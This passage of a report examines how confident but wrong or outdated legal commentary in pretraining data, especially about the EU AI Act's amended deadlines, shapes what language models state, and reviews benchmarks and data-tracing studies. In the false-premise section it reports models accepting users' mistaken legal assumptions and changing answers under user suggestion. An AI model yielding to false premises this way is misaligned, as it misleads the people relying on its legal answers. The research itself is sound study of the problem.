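# Curating pretraining data when fluent sources confidently misstate governance facts

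## What is a governance fact, and how does web text shape what a model says about it?

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from public web pages. Most of what the model can state about laws, regulators and courts comes from this stage. Curation means deciding which pages go into the training text, in what proportions and with what labels. Curating for legal accuracy is difficult because a good deal of web writing on law is articulate and confident but wrong, or was right when written and has since gone out of date.

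Developers have three tools that might help. A quality classifier is a small model that scores documents so that developers can keep only the high-scoring ones. Provenance signals record where a text came from, such as its web address, publisher, date, version or document type. Source reliability weighting gives documents more or less influence in training according to how accurate their source seems to be. To judge any of these tools, developers must define what counts as an error, which takes more care for legal facts than for simple ones such as the capital of France.

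### The parts of a governance fact

A governance fact is a checkable statement about a law, rule, institution or official decision, true for a given jurisdiction and date. To check one, a reader has to identify six parts: the jurisdiction, the instrument (such as a statute or judgment), the provision within it, its legal status, the date for which the statement should hold, and the people it binds. EUR-Lex, the EU's official online register, stores several of these as fields for each act, including its form, authors, languages and date of signature. A reader can find what a provision requires, and of whom, only in the text.

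A sentence can get five parts right and still be false because the sixth is wrong. This mistake is easy to make when writing about the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, or the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 regulation that amended it.

Legal status is one example. The European Parliament voted for the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A journalist who wrote the next morning that EU law now gave companies until December 2027 would have been wrong, because the Omnibus was still a bill. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, had not yet decided. The act came into force only on 27 July, when the journalist's unchanged sentence would have become true.

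Writers can just as easily confuse a proposal with the final law. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed freeing companies from the duty to ensure AI literacy among their staff and making the Commission and member states responsible for fostering it instead. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), softened the duty but left it with companies, which must still "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level. The statement "The Omnibus ended the AI literacy duty for companies" is therefore false of the law, although it fairly describes the proposal.

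A writer can also find the right provision but mistake its effect. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) includes this rule in its correctness criteria for an example question. A model with high-impact capabilities is classed as having "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The claim "The EU bans models above 10²⁵ operations" turns the presumption into a prohibition, but it would still read well in an opinion column.

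A web page can be wrong about who a rule binds. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content. The final text delays this duty by four months, but only for providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. A company launching a new system on 3 August had to comply at once. SAIG's timeline of AI Act deadlines applies the delay to all providers, stating that the duty "now applies from 2 December 2026".

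A law can apply to companies based outside the jurisdiction that passed it. Article 2 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market. The statement "the AI Act binds European companies" therefore leaves out many of the firms the Act binds.

### A date that changed

Much of the web now gives the wrong application dates for the AI Act, though most of it was correct in early 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 113* has the 2024 wording, under which the regulation applies from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for high-risk AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. High-risk uses in fields such as employment, education and credit assessment (Annex III) had no separate date, so the general one applied. Legislators moved the dates after delays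 to the technical standards that companies needed and to the national authorities. Article 1(40) of the amending regulation contains the new dates, and recital 40 gives the old date and the reasons for dropping it.

| Rules | 2024 text | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General date of application | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
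| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

"The AI Act applies from 2 August 2026" is still correct because the general date did not change, but "the AI Act's high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2026" has been false since 27 July. The popular shorthand that the EU delayed the AI Act is also misleading, because it implies that the whole Act was delayed. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against reading the change as a broad pause, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for the transparency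 rules and much of the enforcement.

Old pages stay online after the law changes. *Art. 113 AI Act*, a page from the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, gives 2 August 2026 in its summary as the start date for the high-risk obligations. A label on the page dates the legal text to 12 July 2024 and its retrieval to 18 June 2026, so a careful reader can see that the summary may be out of date. An older European Commission FAQ gives the same start date in a passage explaining why the deadline was at risk. Neither author made a mistake, but a model that learns the sentence without the date of its source has learned a misstatement, meaning a sentence that presents a false governance fact as true.

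The amending regulation itself contains superseded dates. Its first recital describes the AI Act as applying in stages, "with all rules entering into application by 2 August 2027". That was accurate when it was written but became wrong once the regulation took effect, because the last high-risk rules now apply from August 2028. Anyone who read only that recital would get the wrong year from an official source.

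Benchmark writers face the same difficulty. Virgolin and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 110 questions about the AI Act, based its answers on the state of affairs on 1 May 2026 and excluded the Omnibus. They were still evaluating assistants in mid-August, when an assistant that gave the current dates for the high-risk rules would have been right about the law but inconsistent with the benchmark's cut-off.

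### Primary sources and commentary

A primary source is the authoritative text itself, such as a statute, regulation, judgment or official register. Commentary describes or interprets a primary source, such as a news story, law-firm note or blog post. A document from an official body can be either. For example, the Commission's FAQ is commentary, while its proposal is a primary source only for what the Commission proposed.

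Official commentary can be wrong too. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the correct application dates but wrongly gives 29 May 2026 as the date the Council and Parliament adopted the Omnibus. According to a footnote in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June, so the author may have mistaken the month. Nothing in the style reveals the error, and the sentence links to the regulation that contradicts it. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator, gives 8 July as the date the legislators adopted the act, which EUR-Lex lists as the date of signature. This is more imprecise than false, but it shows why a date needs to be tied to a specific event.

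Other commentary offers opinions about the law that no statute could prove right or wrong. In the scholarly blog essay *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". The same passage mentions the Parliament's adoption of the text in June 2026, which anyone can check. Most curation tools handle whole documents, so they keep or drop the opinion and the fact together.

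Commentary on a new law quickly outnumbers the official text. The Spanish firm Cuatrecasas put *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) online on 24 July, the day the act appeared in the Official Journal. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) followed on 27 July, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on the 28th, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) on the 29th, Osborne Clarke's document on the 30th and National Law Review's article on the 31st. These seven pieces in eight days illustrate the imbalance but don't measure it. There is one official text in each language, while every firm has its own clients to inform. Firms also write at each stage of the process. Cuatrecasas had followed the Omnibus on its blog since the Commission's proposal, and Lewis Silkin had covered the negotiations.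 Some of the commentary on any law is therefore about versions that never became law.

Commentary is still needed. Much of the Omnibus consists of instructions to replace or insert points in the 2024 text, and nobody can follow these without that text. Osborne Clarke's redline merges the two, which makes it more useful than the Omnibus alone to a reader, and plausibly to a model.

### From web page to training text

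Developers' recipes differ in detail, but they usually start with a crawl, in which software follows links and saves the pages it finds. The crawl is the best time to record provenance signals, such as the web address and retrieval date, because they are hard to reconstruct later.

Text extraction then strips out menus, advertisements and code, but it can also remove useful information. The publication date of Raposo's essay is in the page's metadata, so an extractor that keeps only body text will discard it. In the Omnibus, the dates of the Parliament's and Council's decisions are in footnote 4, so a tool that drops footnotes also drops the evidence against the Parliament researchers' error.

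Deduplication removes repeated text, so it cuts exact copies of a law more than paraphrases of it. Dozens of sites may host Article 113 word for word, and the software can reduce them all to one copy, while a dozen law-firm notes that paraphrase the article all remain. The old and new wordings of the article also overlap heavily, so software that matches near-duplicates could keep either one, regardless of which is in force.

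Developers next filter the text with hand-written rules and quality classifiers. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) points out that existing filters target overt problems such as spam and toxicity and are not designed to catch plausible contradictions of established facts. Developers then mix the remaining sources, deciding how often to sample each. Source reliability weighting happens mainly at this step, although developers can also apply it during training by scaling how much each document counts.

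Next-token training follows. It can use provenance signals again through metadata conditioning, which attaches a label such as the publisher's web address to each document so that the model can link content to its origin. Later stages include continual pretraining, which continues next-token training on newer text, and training on example answers and on ratings of the model's own answers. These stages can correct particular facts, but they start from what the model learned in pretraining.

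### What prediction rewards

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability p to each token that comes next, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the average of −log p over these tokens. The loss does not measure whether the text states the law correctly. Suppose 100 documents contain the words "the high-risk rules apply from", and that 70 continue with the old date, which is now wrong, and 30 with the new one. The false share, the fraction of documents about a claim that state it wrongly, is 0.7. If nothing else in the documents helps to tell them apart, the model minimizes its loss by giving the old date a probability of 0.7 and the new one 0.3, for an average loss of about 0.61 per document. A model that gave the new date 0.99 and the old one 0.01 would have an average loss of about 3.2, so training would push it back towards the old date.

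Real documents contain other clues. A page from 2025 differs from a page from 2027 in many small ways, and a model can learn to expect a different date in each. Provenance labels are meant to make such clues explicit.

Researchers need a way to measure what training has left in the model. In this literature a "belief" is a measured preference for one version of a claim over a rival version, with no suggestion of inner experience. Churina and colleagues compute it as

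log p(true answer) − log p(false answer),

where both probabilities are conditional on the same prompt. If a model gives the true date a probability of 0.02 and the false date 0.05, the result is log 0.02 − log 0.05, or about −0.92. A negative number means a preference for the false answer. It does not mean that the model will give that answer, since 93% of the probability lies on other continuations, and Churina and colleagues classify the generated answers separately as correct, false or ambiguous.

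Churina and colleagues' measure adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer without dividing by its length, so every extra token lowers the score. This matters more for law than for the general-knowledge questions in their study. Their answers were mostly single tokens, such as Paris and Marseille, while correct legal answers tend to include conditions that make them longer. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, a six-token true answer scores about 2.08 lower than a three-token false one, so the measure favors the false answer only because it is shorter. A fair test of the high-risk deadline would compare "2 December 2027" with "2 August 2026", in a prompt that already names the Annex III systems and the date of the question.

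## How often do models misstate governance facts, and is bad commentary the cause?

Published error rates on tests of legal knowledge run from about 7% to 88%, largely because researchers ask different kinds of questions, so no general rate is worth quoting. Few of these tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to a true and a false answer. Most score the answer the model writes, and many let it search the web or consult documents first. When they do, a wrong answer can come from pretraining, from a page the model has just read, or from bad reasoning about a correct text.

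### A benchmark on the AI Act

The 110-question benchmark by Virgolin and colleagues comes closest to testing the kind of fact discussed so far. For each question, one author wrote an example answer and up to five correctness criteria, and a second author reviewed them. GPT-5.4 then judged each system's answers against every criterion three times. An answer is strictly correct only if it meets all its criteria. In easy mode, a system gets the question once. In hard mode, the question follows a long scripted conversation. A simulated user then objects that the answer may contain hallucinations (false statements made up by the model) and asks again.

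| Baseline system | Strictly correct, easy mode | Strictly correct, hard mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.5 with excerpts retrieved from the Act | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| Search-integrated system from early 2025 | 70.9% | 76.7% |

The authors' company, regenold, ran and funded the challenge, in which four companies and a university lab entered their own assistants. The judge and two of the baselines run on OpenAI models, which might have helped those baselines. However, a human reviewer agreed with the judge on all 50 sampled decisions.

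Virgolin and colleagues tested no system from memory alone, which is the bigger limitation for the question of pretraining. All three baselines had search or retrieval, and the entrants did not have to disclose how their assistants worked. The 89.1% therefore measures GPT-5.5 together with whatever pages it found, not how much of the Act the model learned in training.

Not every failure is a misstatement. The two most frequent failures (45 and 43 of 48 judgments) came from answers such as "not necessarily" where the criterion required a clear no. Virgolin and colleagues concede that this may partly reflect the annotator's preference. Conversely, an assistant that met every criterion could still pass if it added a false claim.

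The judge also rated tone, and 99.2% of its judgments were passes. The entrant with the lowest strict correctness, about 62%, still scored at least 97% for tone, so a reader could infer almost nothing about accuracy from professional wording.

### Two frequent failures

One question was whether the Act fully applies to high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, the start date for most high-risk rules before the Omnibus. Assistants failed 36 of 48 judgments on it. A full answer had to name two groups that the rules do cover, systems for public authorities and the large-scale EU IT systems listed in Annex X. Pharos Labs, the entrant with the best overall score, mentioned the public authorities but omitted Annex X. Law firms may well omit it too, since few of their clients run such systems, and a model could have learned the omission from their commentary. But the baselines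 were instructed to answer in "a few sentences" and the scoring penalized long answers, which could explain the omission just as well.

The other failure looks more like something learned from commentary. When asked for all the risk categories in the AI Act, assistants failed 33 of 48 judgments because they listed "limited risk" without adding that the term has no legal definition. Commentators use it as a label for systems with transparency duties. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a separate dataset of test scenarios, also uses the label. It acknowledges that the Act does not explicitly define limited and minimal risk, yet includes scenarios for both.

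Each of the eight systems received six of the 48 judgments, so the 33 failures must involve at least six systems. An error that so many systems share probably has a common origin. It could be web commentary in the training text, commentary the systems found by searching, or a single underlying model that several of them were built on.

Researchers could separate these explanations fairly easily. They could ask the same models the question without search, and check the answers from GPT-5.5 with retrieval, which received excerpts only from the Act. If GPT-5.5 presented "limited risk" as a legal category there, the idea most likely came from its training. For a model with public training data, they could count the documents that use the label and the share that qualify it. The strongest evidence would come from training two models that differ only in whether their training data included those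 documents.

### Tests from memory

The best-known figures for legal error are now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models specific questions about randomly chosen US federal court cases, such as which court decided the case or who wrote the majority opinion. The models hallucinated between 58% (ChatGPT 4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time, and did better on newer and more prominent cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) says models have improved greatly since then, but notes that prominent law firms were filing hallucinated material in court as recently as April 2026.

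Results on newer tests vary widely depending on what the model has to produce. Choosing among options is the easiest task. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026), a model answered 278 of 300 three-option exam questions correctly from memory (92.7%) and 289 with retrieval, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper explains that a model can often eliminate the wrong options without knowing the provision. It also cites another Polish three-option test on which models scored between the mid-60s and high 70s from memory.

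Reciting a provision is much harder. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) gave 32 models the numbers of German provisions and compared their output with the official text. On the 100 provisions that matter most in a set of public-law exam cases, wording-overlap scores ranged from 7 to 75 out of 100, and only four models scored above 50. Claude Opus 5 reached 90 on a second set, the provisions that German courts cite most. A correct paraphrase loses points on this measure, so a low score does not prove a false belief.

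Describing a rule falls in between, and models do produce fluent misstatements when they try it. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) turned 100 Reddit posts about everyday legal problems into short scenarios and set each in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked three leading models from late 2024 to name and summarize a relevant law, and two lawyers checked the summaries against the real provisions. The error rate varied significantly by city. For one Sydney scenario, a model cited a section of a New South Wales act as the rule on arrest warrants for defendants who fail to appear, but that section covers applications to the Supreme Court after the parole authority revokes an order.

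Automatic scoring can miss misstatements of governance facts. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested two open models, Qwen2.5 and Teuken, on questions about a financial rulebook without showing them the text. Their answers read like plausible regulatory prose but misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing. Yet Qwen's automatic quality score was 0.657 without the rulebook and 0.668 with passages from it.

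These tests show that models get law wrong from memory. They give little evidence of why, because the researchers did not examine what the training data contained about the rules the models got wrong.

### Five causes of a wrong answer

Bad commentary is one of at least five possible causes, and each needs a different remedy. The examples below are invented but use the rules described earlier.

| Cause | Example of a wrong answer | What the training text probably contains |
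|---|---|---|
| The fact was rare | An invented name for a small member state's AI regulator | One mention of the right name, or none |
| The fact was out of date | "Annex III rules apply from August 2026" | Many pages that were right when written |
| The model imitated a common falsehood | "Limited risk is a legal category" | Many pages that make the same mistake |
| The reasoning failed | Applying the delay in content marking to a system launched after the cut-off | The correct rule, which the model can state when asked |
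| The model accepted a false premise | Agreeing with a user that the AI literacy duty has ended | The correct rule, which the model gives in reply to a neutral question |

A model can get rare facts wrong even if every training document is accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a lower bound on how often this happens in models fresh from pretraining. Their hallucination rate on a class of facts should be at least the fraction of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Section numbers and fee amounts, like birthdays, can't be worked out from general knowledge. Removing bad commentary doesn't help a model learn such facts, and it hurts if a deleted page held the only mention of one.

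*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on 115 questions about German provisions that changed after the models' training data ended. In one, a tenant objects by email to a termination. The objection is valid under the text in force since January 2025 but was not before. From memory, GPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome in 40% of cases and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 24%. Both did worse than the roughly 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions because they mostly applied the old rule with confidence, although Claude also declined to answer 22 questions. A model trained only on official statutes up to the same date would have made the same mistakes.

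TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2021, has 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. It calls a model's false answers "imitative falsehoods" when the model gives them because its training text makes them likely. Better prediction does not fix these errors, as the earlier arithmetic on the high-risk deadline showed. Imitation is the cause that best fits the worry about bad commentary, but TruthfulQA tests popular misconceptions, so a high score is little evidence that a model knows the details of a regulation.

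**Failed reasoning.** A model may apply the wrong version of a law even when it can answer questions about the versions correctly. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the facts of Chinese civil cases decided after the Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, and asked them to name the governing provisions in the right version. All nine scored above 70% when the new code applied and below 25% when an older statute did, usually because they cited the new code instead. Yet they scored 88% to 100% on a quiz about which version a provision came from, and above 80% on the rules for choosing between versions. A short hint about those rules raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the older-law cases from about 14% to about 50%. The hint supplied no facts about the case, so much of the failure must lie in how the model applied information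 it already had.

Models do better when they are given the right law. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gave models an article of the AI Act with descriptions of fictional AI systems and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how likely each system was to comply. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median legal expert in 113 of 120 cases. The task tests how well models apply a law but skips the step of finding the right one, which is where the models in the Chinese study went wrong.

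**False premises.** Dahl and colleagues found that models often failed to correct a user's mistaken legal assumption. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) has newer figures for general knowledge rather than law. When users suggested a wrong answer, it swayed frontier models in 0.6% to 5.9% of cases on trivia questions and 3.1% to 11.8% on TruthfulQA misconceptions. The rates may be higher for misconceptions because the models already assigned them some probability, so a user's suggestion was enough to change the answer. If so, bad commentary could make a model easier to mislead even where it does not change the model's usual answer.

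### Tracing an answer to the training text

Researchers can look for the cause of a misstatement by searching the training data for the claim. Many copies of the false claim would suggest that the model imitated them, many outdated pages would suggest that its information is stale, and finding nothing would suggest that the fact is rare. If the data contains the correct rule but the model did not use it, the model may have reasoned badly or accepted a false premise in the question. To tell which, researchers need a second experiment in which they reword the question.

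Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, used such searches to sort errors by whether the pretraining data contained the correct fact, an incorrect one, or neither. Some errors had both correct and incorrect versions in the data. The paper's closest case to a governance fact is where US senators went to college. Across 500 errors per model, the correct college was commonly in the data, which suggests that missing information was not the main problem.

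That result carries over poorly to legal commentary. The correct answer to every senator question was "no", so a model may have erred by accepting what the question suggested. People also publish many mistaken accounts of new laws but have little reason to publish false claims about where senators studied. Only OLMo, among the models in the study, has public training data, so Ravichander and colleagues searched similar public collections for the others.

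Their results for programming are a closer parallel. Models sometimes told users to import software packages that do not exist, and between 38% and 72% of the invented names, depending on the model, appeared in the text collections. Some were names of withdrawn packages or names that worked only inside one project. The source pages were accurate in their original context, much like a 2025 article that gives the old AI Act deadline.

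If a model's training data is public, tracing its answers to that data no longer takes a special research project. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that takes about 4.5 seconds to find word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its full training data, in one case 3.2 billion documents. For most pretraining documents, the user can also see the original web address. A reader who doubts a sentence about the AI Act could check whether it came from a regulator or a blog.

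Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. A missing match is also weak evidence that no document did, because the search can miss paraphrased text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Legal errors would probably be hard to trace for the same reason, since commentators mostly reword one another. The matches may also miss the claim that matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) analyzed moral judgments by an OLMo model and found matching text mostly in the reasoning around a judgment and seldom in the judgment itself.

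Other methods estimate which training examples influenced an answer, whatever their wording. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) planted false facts in a training set, for instance by replacing Canada with Korea, and identified the responsible examples with nearly perfect precision. The experiment used fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training than pretraining. Liu and colleagues consider that influence functions, an older family of such methods, require too much computation for trillions of tokens. So nobody has yet used tracing to show that commentary causes a given share of legal errors.

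### What live search repairs

A model's memory should matter less if it can look up the law. Prior and colleagues tested this by comparing three conditions: memory alone, web search, and a retrieval system that identified the date in the question and supplied only statutes in force on that date. Besides the questions on recent amendments, they wrote others in which an older version of the law governs the case. The table shows the percentage of answers with the correct outcome, excluding questions that need several provisions. Ranges cover two versions of the retrieval system.

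| Question type and model | Memory | Web search | Dated statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently amended law, GPT-5.1 | 40 | 47 | 83 |
| Recently amended law, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 | 63 | 83–87 |
| Older law governs, GPT-5.2 | 50 | 47 | 73 |
| Older law governs, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 | 64 | 79–81 |
| Older law governs, DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 | 40 | 44–50 |

Web search helped the Claude models a lot but the other models very little. The dated statutes did better than web search throughout, but they had an advantage because Prior and colleagues had written the questions from the same collection of laws. On the older-law questions, web search worked markedly better for cases after October 2014 than for earlier ones, probably because search engines favor current versions of the law.

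Part of the difference arises because the OpenAI and Anthropic models chose whether to search and what to search for. A model that is confident in an outdated rule may not search at all, or may search for the rule under its old name. Search barely changed which version of the law GPT-5.1 applied. It got a perfect score for applying the right version in 17% of answers with search and 14% without.

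Giving a model the correct text does not guarantee a correct answer either. When Zubaer and colleagues gave seven models the full text of nearly all the statutes cited in the reference solutions, the models' exam essays improved by only 2 to 6 points out of 100. An essay requires far more than stating a rule, so the gain for simple questions may well be larger. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes earlier work in which models relied on whether a statement appeared in their pretraining data instead of on the premise they were given. A model could likewise rely on its pretraining data when a retrieved statute contradicts it.

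Search can also return the commentary that a model learned its error from. A query about the AI Act's risk categories will probably bring up explainers that list "limited risk", and a model that learned the label from similar pages will get apparent confirmation of it without opening the regulation.

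## When documents disagree, which version does a model learn?

Even carefully edited collections of text contradict themselves. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3% of the facts in Wikipedia conflict with something else in the encyclopedia. Web text about a recently changed law probably contradicts itself more often, because pages written before the change conflict with pages written after it.

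A model that trains on both versions of a claim can give each some probability. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for this inside four small models. They continued the models' pretraining on short biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had a second biography that changed one fact, such as their university. A model processes text in a series of layers, and Pham and colleagues estimated what it would have answered at each one. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the answer became steadily more certain up to about layer 40, whether or not the training text contained conflicts. In the model trained on conflicting biographies, the answer then became less certain as rival answers gained probability.

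Which version a model tends to give users depends on how often each version appears in the training data, whether the wrong documents agree with one another, and the style of the writing.

### How often a version appears

Next-token training pulls a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data, as the arithmetic on the high-risk deadline showed. But people often see only the model's most likely answer, so a small majority of documents can produce a large majority of answers. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured this by training very small models from scratch on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Some solutions were correct, and the rest applied the same false rule to every problem of a given type.

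| False solutions in the training text | Test pairs in which the model favored the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

A model that reproduced the frequencies exactly would favor the false solution in every pair once false solutions were the majority. These models had only 3.5 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and were less exact, but the false rule still gained far more answers than its share of the text.

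Krestnikov's models were trained from scratch on the conflicting solutions, whereas a model in continual pretraining may already have seen the right version many times. Churina and colleagues found that increasing the share of false documents also changes the answers of models that had already learned the right ones.

### Errors that scatter and errors that agree

Which version a model learns can depend on whether the wrong documents repeat the same error, which the false share doesn't measure. Suppose half the documents give the right date for the high-risk rules and the other half are split evenly among five wrong dates. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the right date 50% of the time and each wrong date 10% of the time. If all the wrong documents give the same date, the model gives that date as often as the right one.

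| Documents | Right date | Each wrong date | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 right, 50 spread over five wrong dates | 50% | 10% | Right |
| 50 right, 50 with the same wrong date | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| 30 right, 70 spread over seven wrong dates | 30% | 10% | Right |
| 30 right, 70 with the same wrong date | 30% | 70% | Wrong |

The last two rows have the same false share, 0.7, but the model's most likely answer is right in one and wrong in the other. A developer who knows only the false share therefore cannot predict which answer the model will most likely give.

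Splitting can also mislead researchers. In the first row, a test that compares the right date with just one of the wrong dates gives the right date 50 / (50 + 10), or 83%, of the probability. The model seems to favor the truth, although half its probability is on wrong dates. Krestnikov avoids this with the aggregate share, which counts every wrong answer that the process generating the errors could have produced:

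share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

For the first row, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.1), or 50%, the same as for the second row. When correct and wrong documents are equally common, a model that only reproduces frequencies has a share of 50% no matter how the errors are distributed, so a share well above 50% means something other than frequency favors the correct answer.

### Krestnikov's experiments

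For the main experiment, Krestnikov generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one wrong step-by-step solution. In one set of training texts, every wrong solution contained its own random error, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In another, the errors were coherent, meaning that all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. The table gives the aggregate share of the correct solution.

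| Model size (parameters) | Against random errors | Against a coherent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a 59.0% share against random errors, nine points more than frequency explains. The figure would have been 77.6% if Krestnikov had compared it only with the single error in the training text. The share was 59.4% on a second set of problems at the same model size.

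Small models spread probability over answers that never appeared in training, so the low shares in the smaller models do not mean that those models favored errors. In a related test with no false solutions, the smallest model still put about a third of the probability on wrong answers.

The correct solution had no advantage at any size over false solutions that followed the coherent rules. The shares were slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, the same length effect that penalizes long legal answers. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

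The type of error also affected what the models wrote. The 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of new problems when their training text contained random errors, but only 35.5% when it contained coherent ones. Even with four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one, the correct solution still received 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

Krestnikov first explained the difference by compression, which the paper's title still refers to, but that explanation failed a test. A model that predicts text well in effect stores it compactly, and one false rule takes up less room than thousands of unrelated errors. If compression were the reason, the correct answer's share would rise as the false rule became more complicated. Krestnikov tested rules that required 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored numbers, and at 86 million parameters the share did not rise with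 complexity but was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively.

An earlier experiment seemed to support compression. When Krestnikov used two false rules per problem type instead of one, the model favored the correct solution in 79% of pairs, up from 47%. But the aggregate share stayed at 48%, so the apparent gain came from splitting the false answers between two rules. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and now treats compression only as the idea that motivated the experiments.

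Not every coherent error competes with the truth on equal terms. The rule with one stored number added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. Although this error is coherent, the correct answer held 55.6% against it at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. This exception matters for law because many legal misstatements also get a single detail wrong in an otherwise accurate account.

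Krestnikov repeated the comparison in larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, using problems that were not in the training text. The models favored the correct answer in 54.5% to 56.8% of cases when the errors were random, and in 49.3% to 50.7% when the errors followed coherent rules.

Krestnikov also tried errors that varied from problem to problem but were predictable from the last digit of one number in the problem. The correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45%. It still beat the wrong answer in the training text, by about 65% to 35% in a 474-million-parameter model. The remaining probability was on other wrong answers, so the fall may partly reflect these models' greater uncertainty about the arithmetic.

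Pages about superseded law produce predictable errors of this kind. Pages written before the Omnibus give one outdated date for the uses in Annex III and another for the products in Annex I, so a model can learn to give the outdated date that matches the annex named in the question.

### From mathematics to legal facts

The nine-point advantage may not exist for legal facts. Correct solutions in mathematics follow from a few shared rules, so learning some solutions helps a model predict others. A reader could not work out from the rest of the AI Act that the Annex III rules start on 2 December 2027, so a model has to learn that date from documents that state it, the same way it would learn a wrong date.

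The result for coherent errors probably carries over better. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them altered consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. The models favored the true version in only 46% to 49% of pairs. Krestnikov could not fairly compare this with random replacements, because a paragraph with several names has too many possible wrong versions to count.

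Splitting should apply to law too, because it depends only on how often each version appears. This assumes the model has no clues, such as a page's age, for telling good documents from bad.

One result suggests that models can become less likely to favor a coherent error when it conflicts with other text. When Krestnikov added steps that checked results across different types of problem, models favored the correct solution in 60% to 71% of pairs, even though the false rule was consistent. Krestnikov did not measure the aggregate share here, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A legal parallel would be the claim that the Omnibus ended the AI literacy duty, which is hard to reconcile with later guidance on how companies should comply with that duty.

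### Commentators who copy one another

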